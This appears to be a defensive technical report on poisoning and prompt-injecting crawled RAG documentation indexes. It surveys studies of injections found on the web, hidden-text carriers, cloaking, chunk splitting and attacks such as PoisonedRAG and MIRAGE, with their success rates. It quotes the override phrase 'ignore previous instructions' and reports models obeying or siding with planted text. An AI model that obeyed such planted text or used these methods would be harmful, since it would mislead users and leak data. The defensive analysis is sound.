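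The last assumption is too generous, because a page can display comments without accepting new ones from strangers. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues count 372,883 pages with comments, of which 84,429 (23%) let people post without an account. These totals are too large to come from the 181,857 pages in the main analysis, so the 23% is only a rough guide. Applying it would reduce the estimate from 2.4% to about 0.55%. But accounts are often free, so requiring one does not necessarily keep strangers out. Only 41 of the 1,651 pages running the forum program phpBB accepted posts without an account. Having to register would hinder someone posting on thousands of forums much more than someone interested in a single product.

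The 71.9% figure is more useful to an operator than the 3.4% figure, because the operator can check directly which pages accept outside text. On community.example.com, practically all pages do. If the extraction software treated forum posts like comments, about seven in ten planted posts would reach the index. The true share could be higher, because extraction software is designed to keep a page's main content, and on a forum page that is the posts.

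The filters in the study did not remove false statements. In one trial, a language model wrote a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page containing it passed with a quality score almost 300 times the required minimum. Some developers use a language model to rewrite training data in better prose, so the researchers also tested whether planted text survives this step. False claims that one company or product is better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents, compared with 1% for text designed to make a model repeat its preceding instructions.

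Advertisements were a poor way to get text into a page. The researchers found no text ads in more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages, because advertising networks fill the slots only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most of the ads appeared in frames from other sites, so their text was not part of the page itself. None of the text in the remaining slots came from advertisers.

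Graf and colleagues cite earlier research in which 250 documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the pretraining data. An attacker may need only one post to influence a company's documentation assistant, if it is on a page that the company crawls.

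### A count of injections on the public web

HALFLIFE estimates what an attacker could do. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for prompt injections already on the web. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl (1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts) for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions" and many variants of it.

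The search produced 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers grouped similar matches and checked whether the text was meant as an instruction to an AI system. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in a million and one host in 87,000.

The researchers accepted matches without review only when they were in HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a web server sends with each page and that browsers do not display. They reasoned that a phrase like "ignore previous instructions" is very unlikely to be there by accident.

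They also recorded who had placed each injection:

| Who placed the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site operators | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors of content such as job postings | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, for example in comments | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

Users account for a small share of the injections but for 81 of the 285 hosts, or 28%. Operators' share of injections is so large partly because they can add the same line to every page of a site with one setting. The number of hosts is therefore the better measure for a company deciding which sites to crawl, and on 37% of the affected hosts the injections came from contributors or users.

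HTTP headers contained 5,408 of the injections, or 45% of the total and 55.5% of those placed by site operators. A crawler that stores only the text of a page would not index these.

To study the aims of the injections, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. Some of the 15,387 injections had several aims, so the rows below add up to more than that:

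| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive injections are instructions to produce useless output, and the most common template in the collection is an instruction to output random numbers. Many people evidently put these lines on their own sites to annoy or keep out companies that collect text with AI. The lines would be a nuisance in a documentation index, but they seldom promote a specific falsehood. Models rarely obeyed the injections in the researchers' own trials.

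Among the injections that promote something, a smaller group of 542 tell the model to cite a particular source, which is closer to what an attacker would want from a documentation assistant. Of these, 541 are from one site. They present the page as the authoritative source on its topic and tell the model to trust no other. Attempts to steal data or run commands mostly target customer-support assistants, which may have access to customer records and internal systems. The researchers found 157 injections that try to run commands, on 24 hosts.

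The injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less popular ones. Job sites and web-hosting companies had elevated rates even at some of the higher popularity levels.

### Other searches

In April 2026, Google's threat intelligence team described a similar search of Common Crawl. The team looked for well-known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and attempts to get useful context into AI summaries. Other messages were meant to keep AI agents away, and one of them sent agents to a page that never finishes loading.

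The team also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but described them as unsophisticated. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and the team saw few signs of the advanced methods researchers had published. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the case counts, so the rise could be a few dozen cases or several thousand.

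The security company Forcepoint published ten examples from live websites at about the same time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that they were intended to commit financial fraud, destroy data and steal API keys, among other things. It lists software that indexes pages for RAG among the systems at risk. The examples show that some attackers have criminal aims, but ten selected cases do not show how common such pages are. Forcepoint's search also started from phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

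*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) describes a scan by Signals Corps, which sells software for protecting AI agents. The scan covered 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl. It found 7,959 sites that sent a header written for AI systems, but only 30 that attempted an injection, and 22 of those sent pranks. The great majority of the other sites pointed agents to another resource, usually a file called llms.txt. The low number is more believable because Signals Corps has a commercial interest in making the threat look large.

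An llms.txt file is a short guide for language models that normally describes a website and lists its most useful pages. In a second scan, Andrews's employer checked the llms.txt files of 113,457 sites and found injection attempts in two of them.

A larger study with no vendor behind it had similar results. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 files and flagged ten as serious injections. Six of the ten proved to be false alarms when the researchers read them. The other four included a joke about poisoning crawler logs and a request that the reader become a catgirl. Another 102 files contained promotional instructions, such as to always recommend the site's product, and 3,793 mildly steered the model, for example towards particular pages.

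### Install commands for packages that nobody owns

A different search of llms.txt files found a much more common problem: references to software packages or domains that nobody had registered. The security researcher Alon Hertz examined 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. He found files with such references on 120 of them, according to *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026). The 120 files contained 227 commands for installing software.

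An outsider could exploit such a file without editing it, by registering the missing name and publishing a malicious package under that name. Hertz registered some of the names and published harmless packages that reported each installation. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company in less than an hour, and dozens more followed. The packages also recorded which program started each installation, and these programs included coding agents such as Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

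About 1.9% of the domains Hertz examined had this problem, while Common Crawl found genuine injections in fewer than one in 100,000 files. Hertz chose large companies, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A search for injection phrases would miss these files because an ordinary install command contains no suspicious words. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* attributes the danger to outdated documentation and to documentation containing names an AI invented.

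A documentation index can contain the same mistake if a page recommends a package that its developer has since deleted. In Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), Hertz says, "Agents treat vendor docs as ground truth," and adds that the people supervising them don't question the documents either. An operator can check for this by extracting every install command from the index and looking up the package names in the relevant registries. This would find missing packages, but not ones an attacker has already claimed.

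### What keyword searches miss

Khodayari and colleagues and Common Crawl describe their counts as lower bounds. A search for known phrases can miss new wordings, disguised text and other languages, and a text search cannot find instructions inside images. Common Crawl's archive also leaves out most social media and other pages behind a login.

A site may also show different pages to different visitors. In the Signals Corps header scan, 136 sites sent a header labeling the visiting crawler as an AI bot. A server that can recognize Common Crawl's crawler could send it a harmless page and send malicious text only to another crawler, so the malicious text would not appear in Common Crawl's archive.

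All of these searches would miss a plain false statement, such as the hot-dog ranking, which is the most serious gap for a documentation index. For example, a forum user could answer a question about a connection error by recommending that everyone turn off certificate checks, which would let an attacker intercept the connection. Even a careful reader might mistake this attack for well-meant bad advice.

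Keyword searches also produce many false alarms, especially in technical text. Khodayari and colleagues rejected about half of their matches. Of Common Crawl's six false alarms, two came from a blog explaining how language models work and one from a programming library's documentation. A company whose own product uses language models may have many such pages, so automatically removing every match could delete legitimate pages, such as the security chapter of its manual.

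### Why a low average says little about one site

If eight pages in a million contain a known injection, an index of 10,000 randomly chosen pages would contain 0.08 such pages on average, so most indexes would contain none. This is reassuring for an operator worried only about picking up stray injections written for other systems.

The average covers 24.8 million hosts, and hardly anyone has a reason to attack most of them through a documentation assistant. It therefore does not measure the risk from an attacker who wants to influence a particular assistant. Such an attacker chooses a site because the company crawls it, and can put a planted page in the index by posting one thread on community.example.com, however rare such pages are elsewhere.

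The share of planted pages in the whole index can also be misleading, because a retriever selects pages relevant to the question. *ImportSnare* (2025) tested an attack on DeepSeek-V3, using an index of programming documentation, to make the model recommend a package called `matplotlib_safe` instead of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The attack's success rate began to rise when poisoned documents exceeded 3% of those mentioning matplotlib, or 0.01% of the whole index. In an index of 10,000 documents with 33 about matplotlib, that is one document.

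The experiment covered one library and one model, so the 3% threshold may not apply elsewhere. But a forum post about a rare error code, with only one or two other relevant pages in the index, would be far above it.

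## Which hidden text survives conversion into chunks

Planted text can influence an answer only if it remains after a page is converted into chunks. Visitors could not see about 87% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, because the page's styling hid them or they were in a part of the server's response that browsers do not display. Whether an index stores such text depends mostly on the converter.

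A browser reads a page's HTML, applies its style rules (CSS) and draws the result. Most converters read the same HTML and keep the words between the tags, but ignore the style rules. Here is a harmless example:

```
<p>Restart the service after installing.</p>
<p style="display:none">This guide covers version 4.</p>
<!-- Reviewed in March -->
<img src="ports.png" alt="Diagram of the open ports">
```

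A visitor sees the first sentence and the diagram. A plain HTML-to-text converter would normally output both sentences. A Markdown converter would normally add the alt text, which describes the image for people who cannot see it. Neither would keep the comment in the third line.

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, ran a small test with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. The instructions in an HTML comment and in alt text never reached a model. Three others, hidden with `display:none`, white text or a one-pixel element, arrived as ordinary text, as did a visible note. The AI assistants tested reported all four as untrusted and obeyed none.

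### What each kind of software keeps

The table shows which hidden text three common kinds of software normally keep. The last column assumes the crawler loads the page in a headless browser and reads its text through `innerText`, a standard browser property.

| Where the text is | HTML-to-text converter | HTML-to-Markdown converter | Headless browser, displayed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element hidden with `display:none` | keeps | keeps | drops |
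| Text in the background colour | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Tiny or off-screen text | keeps | keeps | usually keeps |
| HTML comment | drops | drops | drops |
| Alt text | usually drops | usually keeps | drops |
| Page description and other metadata | usually drops | usually drops | drops |
| HTTP headers | never receives them | never receives them | drops |
| Invisible Unicode characters | keeps | keeps | keeps |

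Many crawlers use a headless browser only to run a page's scripts, then pass the resulting HTML to a converter. For these crawlers, one of the first two columns applies, and text hidden by CSS still gets through. A headless browser can provide either the full HTML or the visible text, and the test software in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) saved both for each page. An operator who turns on browser rendering should check which of the two the crawler stores.

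Even `innerText` keeps white text on a white background, because it checks whether the browser displays an element, not whether a person can read it. *PhantomLint* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden prompts, calls matching the text colour to the background the most common hiding method. Other methods include covering the text with an image and moving it to extreme coordinates. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,397 injections hidden by colour or low contrast and only 281 hidden by CSS display and visibility settings. A filter that removes only `display:none` elements would therefore miss most text hidden by styling.

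Such a filter can also delete real documentation. Many sites put installation instructions for Windows, macOS and Linux in separate tabs and use `display:none` to hide all but the selected one. If the filter removes the hidden tabs, the assistant may be able to retrieve instructions for only one system. An operator should check for tabs and collapsed sections before turning on the filter.

HTML converters normally drop comments, but importing Markdown files directly from a code repository may keep them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) lists comments and invisible Unicode characters among the text that GitHub does not display but software receives in the raw file. In the example, the rendered page of the sample-code repository would be safer in this respect than its raw README.

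Some pages also contain JSON-LD, a block of structured data for search engines. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, placed unique codes in different parts of test pages and asked AI services to report them. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's services returned the codes from ordinary HTML but none from JSON-LD or other script blocks. An indexing crawler may work differently, particularly if it stores titles and descriptions as separate fields.

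Invisible Unicode characters are the best way to hide text for an attacker who can only post on a forum. Forum software usually strips CSS from posts, but these characters are part of the text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 130 of them on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub, and all four sites preserved every one.

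Converters also differ in how they handle ordinary text. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), the extraction library trafilatura marks list items but not headings by default, while the Markdown converter html2text marks both. It is therefore best to test the actual crawler by putting a different harmless phrase in each carrier on a test page, running a sync and searching the index for the phrases.

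### Cloaking

With cloaking, a server sends different versions of a page to different visitors. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes three ways to tell visitors apart: the User-Agent name in the request, the network address, and whether the visitor runs JavaScript.

Zychlinski built an internal website with a page of API documentation. When the server detected an AI agent, it sent a different page with a request to authenticate using a secret key from the developer's machine. The attack succeeded against the coding tool Cursor with all three models Zychlinski tried. A crawler that only collects text would not hand over a key, but a server could send it false documentation the same way and would not need to hide the text.

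Cloaking of this kind seems to be rare on popular sites. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages both under the names of AI agents and as an ordinary browser, and could compare the results on 4,705 popular sites. A visitor named ChatGPT-User received altered content on 4.6% of them, and a bot with an unfamiliar name did on 2.9%, so most of the changes were not specific to AI.

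Only four sites sent AI agents text addressed to AI that they did not send to browsers. On three of these sites, the text accompanied documentation, including two sets of pages written for coding agents. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent a bank's sponsored text to AI agents but not to people.

Chen and colleagues used the names of well-known agents, so they would not have found a server that reacts only to one company's indexing crawler. The operator can look for such a server by opening a sample of pages in an ordinary browser on another network and comparing them with the stored text. Some pages will differ only because of normal changes such as rotating headlines. Chen and colleagues flagged 7.2% of sites by chance when they did not allow for these changes. They reduced this to about 1% by loading each page several times as a browser and measuring how much it changed on its own.

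The crawled text can also differ from what visitors see when nobody intends to deceive. If a site uses JavaScript to display the banner "This page describes an old version", a crawler that does not run scripts stores the outdated instructions without the warning.

### The Hidden-in-Plain-Text benchmark

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) measures how often hidden instructions change a RAG system's answers. Its benchmark contains 6,200 social-media-style pages, with instructions in five carriers: hidden elements, off-screen text, alt text, ARIA labels (descriptions for screen readers) and invisible zero-width characters. Each page has a counterpart for comparison.

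They indexed the pages with BM25, a keyword retriever, and with dense retrievers, which compare embeddings. By default, the system gave the top five chunks to a language model. The four models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the prompt already told them not to follow instructions in the retrieved text. Guo and Wei tested three further defences:

- Sanitization removes or neutralizes hidden elements, off-screen elements and risky attributes before indexing.
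- Unicode normalization converts variant characters to a standard form and strips invisible control characters.
- Attribution-gated prompting requires a citation in every sentence of the answer, and the system regenerates any sentence without one.

The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model followed the planted instruction:

| Carrier | No added defence | Sanitization | Normalization | All three |
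|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 5.0 |
| Off-screen text | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Alt text | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 4.8 |
| ARIA labels | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Average | 24.9 | 13.1 | 21.3 | 4.7 |

An operator needs both sanitization and normalization, because sanitization did almost nothing against zero-width characters and normalization did almost nothing against CSS. Averaging the better of the two results for each carrier gives about 10%, so attribution-gated prompting probably accounts for much of the remaining drop to 4.7%.

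The benchmark's software kept alt text and ARIA labels, which many converters drop. If an operator's converter drops them, text hidden there would pose no risk, with or without the other defences.

Guo and Wei also tested 2,350 real pages from blogs, product documentation and technical forums. They collected the pages by crawling two links deep from seed URLs, much as a company would. Without the added defences, the models followed 22.7% of the original instructions and 28.9% of those adapted to get past defences. With all three defences, the rates fell to 4.3% and 5.4%.

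The sanitization filter made the whole process only 3.1% slower and the normalization filter less than 0.5% slower, and the share of questions the system could answer fell by only about two percentage points. But normalization can damage technical text. NFKC, the standard form that Guo and Wei used, turns 10² into 102. An operator could avoid this by stripping only the invisible characters.

Leaving code samples out of the filtering altogether is risky. In Guo and Wei's analysis, 31% of the attacks that got past the defences used invisible or look-alike characters in code.

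### What a model loses when a page becomes plain text

The representation of a page also affects how a model reacts to an instruction in it. In a separate experiment, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from real pages and asked 13 models to summarize each page in four representations, for a total of 5,200 trials. They checked every response by hand.

| Representation | Model followed the injection | Trial ended in an error |
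|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the HTML stripped | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models were the most vulnerable, following 8.0% of the injections in plain text, while the other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference between representations to cues in the page's structure. The model can infer that text is not part of the article if the HTML marks it as hidden or places it inside a comment, but conversion to plain text removes these cues.

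Errors make the comparison less clear. Some HTML and raw responses were too long for a model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, and a model that fails to produce a summary cannot follow the injection. Leaving out the failed trials raises the rate to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, still well below the rate for plain text. But long inputs caused the most failures in small models, so the loss of their trials may explain part of the remaining gap.

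These rates are far lower than the 24.9% in Guo and Wei's benchmark. One likely reason is that Khodayari and colleagues used whatever site owners and visitors had written, including many crude requests for random numbers. The models and tasks also differed. Neither study's results predict the success rate for a particular documentation assistant.

A RAG index should still generally store plain text or light Markdown. HTML tags would take up much of each chunk, and the model would have to process them for every answer. Raw pages also contain comments and metadata that a converter would remove. A better option than storing raw pages is to check which elements are hidden, and remove or label them, before converting the page, because a filter applied to the plain text later cannot determine whether a sentence was visible.

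In six trials, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

### Linked PDF and Office files

Some crawlers fetch linked files even from outside the crawl scope, and text can be hidden in these files in ways specific to their format. A PDF can contain text in a mode that draws neither the outline nor the inside of the letters, so the text is in the file but invisible on the page.

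*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested whether detectors can find instructions hidden in PDFs. PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for prompt injection, received only the extracted text and caught about a quarter of the 973 PDFs with hidden instructions. A detector that also examined the PDF's structure caught all but two, although it wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. All the files were synthetic and came from one generator, so the second detector would probably do worse on real documents. The comparison still supports checking a PDF before converting it to text.

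Office files have a similar problem. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) examined ten widely used extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. In 19 places in these files, such as hidden slides and hidden rows, at least one extractor output text that a person would not see. In 12 other places, at least one extractor dropped text that a person would see. For example, several skipped the footers of Word documents, so a safety limit in a manual's footer could be lost.

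*Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) found that converters with broad coverage, such as markitdown and Apache Tika, also extracted text from more hidden places. An operator who switches to one of them to recover missing footers should therefore repeat the test with harmless phrases in hidden places.

### How chunk boundaries split planted text

After conversion, the software cuts the text into chunks, and a boundary can fall in the middle of a planted passage. One chunk might then mention the question without the false answer, and the other might contain the answer without the words that help the retriever find it.

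The chance of a split depends on three lengths, measured in tokens: the passage *L*, the chunk *c* and the overlap between neighbouring chunks *o*. If the passage fits into one chunk and starts at a random position, the chance that no chunk contains all of it is

P(split) = max(0, (L − o − 1) / (c − o))

Without overlap, a 40-token passage has a 39/128 chance, or about 30%, of being split between 128-token chunks so that no chunk contains all of it. With an overlap of 13 tokens, roughly 10% of the chunk, the chance falls to about 23%. With an overlap of 39 tokens or more, at least one chunk always contains the whole passage. Overlap therefore helps keep planted text together as well as legitimate explanations.

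Attackers can also write text that still works after it is split. *Confundo* describes a language model trained to write short false passages for specific questions. The training software cut each passage at a random point, tested both parts, and rewarded the model according to the more effective one. The model therefore learned to write passages in which at least one part would still work wherever the cut fell, often by repeating the question's wording along with the false answer.

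In tests with questions about Harry Potter and chunks of 128 tokens, these passages produced the attacker's answer 88% of the time. The success rate fell to about 60% without the part of the training that prepares passages for document processing. The best of the older attacks reached 54% against one of the two target systems. The new passages were also shorter, averaging about 31 words compared with 115.

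Larger chunks slightly reduced the new attack's success, because a short false passage has less influence when more ordinary text surrounds it. Success rates also changed little in Guo and Wei's tests, by at most 2.2 percentage points (in the median) between chunks of 256, 512 and 768 tokens. Changing the chunk size is therefore a weak defence, so operators can choose the size that gives the best answers.

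*Confundo* also proposes combining these passages with CSS so that site owners can stop others from using their content without permission. The test used a homepage for a fictitious academic, with false passages hidden by `display:none`. A RAG system built from the scraped HTML could answer 40 questions about the academic correctly before the passages were added and only two afterwards, although the page looked the same to visitors. The test covered a single page under its owner's control, but it shows that hidden text can survive both scraping and chunking.

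### What sanitization cannot remove

Sanitization may remove a false statement that the blogger in the example hides with CSS, but it will leave the same statement in place if the blogger writes it as an ordinary paragraph, because sanitization is meant to preserve visible text. In Guo and Wei's benchmark, visible commands in the body of the page made up 49% of the attacks that got past the defences.

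Checking whether the text reads naturally does not help much either. Some filters measure perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the wording a low probability. The false passages in *Confundo* had an average perplexity of about 13, so by this measure they looked more natural than the real text in the Harry Potter dataset, which scored about 23.

Removing hidden text is still worthwhile because it forces attackers to use text that other users and moderators can see. But the crawler may collect a false answer before anyone corrects it.

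## From a planted chunk to a wrong answer

Suppose a user of the example forum posts a false explanation of an error message, and the crawler stores it before anyone replies. The post is now one chunk among thousands. It leads to a wrong answer only if somebody asks about that error, the retriever returns the chunk, and the model relies on it.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) expresses these last two steps as conditions that a planted text must meet. The text must rank among the top *k* results for the question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's answer when it has the text as context (the generation condition).

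The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question matches it very closely but gives the model no false answer to repeat, while a convincing false story may not resemble the question enough to rank highly. Zou and colleagues therefore combined a copy of the question with about 30 words supporting the false answer. For "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", those words described Tim Cook joining OpenAI from Apple.

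PoisonedRAG tested 100 questions from each of three public datasets, using indexes of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. For each question, the attack planted five texts in the index, and the system gave the top five search results to Google's PaLM 2. The model gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions across the three datasets. The attacker had to know the question but needed no access to the retriever or the model.

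Results for the separate parts on Natural Questions (NQ), one of the three datasets, show why an attacker needs both:

| Planted text | Planted share of the top five | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the question only | 100% | 3% |
| False story only | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

The false story worked fairly often even without the copied question, and it worked every time on another dataset, HotpotQA. A filter that looks for copied questions would therefore miss many usable attacks.

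Planted texts don't have to outnumber genuine ones to change the model's answer. With one planted text among the five results, the model gave the attacker's answer to 48% of the NQ questions. The rate was 76% with two planted texts and 100% with five.

These rates are slightly too high for some models, because Zou and colleagues counted any answer containing the attacker's phrase as a success. One such answer credited a musical to the false composer only "in an alternate universe" and then named the real one. When the researchers read the answers themselves, GPT-4's rate on NQ fell from 97% to 92%.

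### Attacks with a single document

An attacker may not be able to plant five texts, and rarely knows exactly how users will word a question. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that requires only one planted document and no knowledge of the index, the retriever, the model or the users' questions. The attacker does need a genuine document that contains the fact to be falsified, such as a page of the public manual on the example site.

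The attack begins with a language model writing questions that six kinds of reader, from novice to expert, might ask about the fact. The model then rewrites the document around a false version of the fact and includes some of the questions in the text. Finally, it revises the document for up to 20 rounds. A retriever and a language model that the attacker controls help score each draft on how well it matches the questions and how often it misleads.

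Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections, using test questions that the attack had not used. The system gave the top five documents to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

| Collection | Documents in the index | Planted document retrieved | Attacker's answer, if retrieved | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical literature | about 40,100 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| Financial reports | about 2,110 | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
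| News events | about 3,110 | 100% | 74.8% | 74.8% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The attack did much worse when a single document had to falsify many facts, with overall success between 16% and 19%. An attacker would therefore do better targeting one fact, such as the meaning of one error code.

*ToxicRAG* also plants one document per question, but its attacker knows the question. The document reads like a correction. It acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that made it obsolete, and names institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters gave the attacker's answer to 61% to 91% of the questions. When PoisonedRAG was limited to one document, the rate was 22% to 46%.

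The highest of these rates came from a tiny index. For the NQ questions, it contained 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of its passages were planted. The MS-MARCO tests, with 9,139 genuine passages, are a better guide to a real index, and the attack succeeded 61% to 63% of the time there.

Most of these experiments used small or older models, and none measured success rates on the leading models of late 2026. But Chen and colleagues tried two examples on GPT-5 with web search. They put false reports on a made-up news site and added its address to those the model could consult.

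One report concerned a plane crash in Pennsylvania. Reuters had reported five injured passengers. The planted page cited a nonexistent official press release and reported two injured pedestrians but no injuries on board. The model detected the conflict but chose the planted page, partly because that page cited official sources, and its output suggested that the other reports were early accounts. Two selected examples cannot establish a success rate, but this one shows that a capable model can choose a false answer even when it also has the correct one.

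### Rerankers and other defences

In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026), Yang, Liang and colleagues found that adding a reranker, a model that reorders retrieved chunks, stops many older attacks. Their system retrieved 100 chunks and kept the best five after reranking. They trained the reranker only on harmless text and added the user's question to every candidate, so that a planted copy of the question gave no advantage.

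With Meta's Llama 3 8B as the answering model, the reranker reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on NQ from 72.6% to 34.8%. The success rate of an attack that planted explicit instructions fell from 67.2% to 2.4%.

Yang and colleagues then wrote planted texts that a reranker would rank highly. The texts state the false answer immediately, use an authoritative tone, add plausible context and stay on the subject. This attack, called P2A, needs no access to the system and succeeded on 63.0% of the same questions. A stronger version, P3A, also changes about 1% of the characters to raise the score the reranker gives the text. It requires access to the reranker and succeeded on 72.2% of the questions.

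Both attacks used five documents per question. With one document, P3A still reached 58.6% on NQ but only 31.6% on MS-MARCO. Even without an attack, the system answered only 37.4% of the NQ questions correctly.

A reranker is hard to turn into a security filter because it should rank direct, focused answers with supporting detail first. Adding one as a defense against MIRAGE changed no measure by more than 3.1 percentage points. MIRAGE works its questions into ordinary prose, so the reranker had no obvious copy of the question to rank lower.

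The researchers tried other defences too. The table gives overall success rates, on NQ for PoisonedRAG and P3A and on the biomedical collection for MIRAGE:

| Defence | Attack | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the user's question | PoisonedRAG | 97% | 87% |
| Rewording the user's question | P3A | 72.2% | 63.8% |
| Rewording the user's question | MIRAGE | 59.3% | 55.8% |
| Rewording the retrieved documents | MIRAGE | 59.3% | 56.3% |
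| Warning the model about suspicious text | MIRAGE | 59.3% | 55.3% |
| Retrieving 20 documents instead of 5 | MIRAGE | 59.3% | 59.7% |
| RobustRAG | P3A | 72.2% | 69.2% |
| TrustRAG | P3A | 72.2% | 48.0% |

Rewording has little effect because a false statement remains false when reworded. Retrieving more documents has two opposite effects, which cancelled out when 20 documents were retrieved. The retriever returned the planted document more often (95.1% instead of 75.7%), but the model gave the attacker's answer less often when it received that document (62.8% instead of 78.3%).

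RobustRAG processes the retrieved passages separately and then combines the results. Answering 100 questions took about 3 minutes without a defence, 17 with TrustRAG and 25 with RobustRAG. TrustRAG helped most, but even with it, P3A succeeded on nearly half the questions.

### The full chain for a crawled site

Like most poisoning experiments, all four studies start with the planted text already in the index. Zou and colleagues support this assumption for Wikipedia by citing research that found an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents. That figure has very little bearing on a documentation crawler, because its operator chooses which sites to include.

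The experiments also mostly skip the conversion of pages into chunks. Chen and colleagues retrieved whole documents, which averaged about 8,300 characters in the news collection. A crawler's indexing software would usually split a page of that length. *Confundo* is an exception, because its training prepared its passages for such splits.

For a crawled site, P(indexed) divides into two factors, which turns the earlier three-factor formula into a chain of four:

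P(success) = P(reached) × P(survives | reached) × P(retrieved | survives) × P(used | retrieved)

"Reached" means that the crawler fetches the page while the planted text is on it, and "survives" means that the text is still usable after conversion and chunking. Each factor is conditional on the steps before it.

The numbers below are invented to show how the chain works. They describe a false answer in a thread on community.example.com:

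| Setting | Reached | Survives | Retrieved | Used | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole forum in scope | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Whole forum in scope, better reranker | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Only threads approved by staff | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Forum out of scope | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

A crawl policy mainly changes the first factor. If the crawl excludes the forum, the attacker needs another route, such as a documentation edit that a maintainer approves, and that route has its own chain of factors.

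The first factor matters even more against an attacker who tries repeatedly. Suppose the attacker posts ten threads about ten different error codes. If the crawler reaches either all of them or none, and the later steps are independent for each thread, the chance of at least one success is

0.9 × (1 − (1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6)^10) ≈ 0.89

The attacker can keep posting until the bracketed term is close to 1, so a reranker that halves one of the later factors only slows the attack. The scope rule applies to the whole forum at once, and the total can never exceed the first factor.

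A crawl policy can also affect the later factors, sometimes in the attacker's favor. If a low depth limit excludes the manual's page about an error code but includes the forum, the planted thread may be the only relevant text in the index.

### Why a documentation index can be easier to poison

A very large index offers little protection, because a planted chunk competes only with chunks relevant to the same question. Zou and colleagues also tried an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and their attack still succeeded on 95% of the NQ questions.

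The amount of competition varies greatly between questions about a product. Suppose an attacker plants one chunk about installing the product and another about a rare error code, and each has a similarity of 0.82 to its question. With invented scores for the genuine chunks, the top five might be:

| Rank | "How do I install the product?" | "What does error 4172 mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Installation guide, 0.86 | **Planted chunk, 0.82** |
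| 2 | Quick-start page, 0.84 | Reference manual, 0.78 |
| 3 | **Planted chunk, 0.82** | Release notes, 0.61 |
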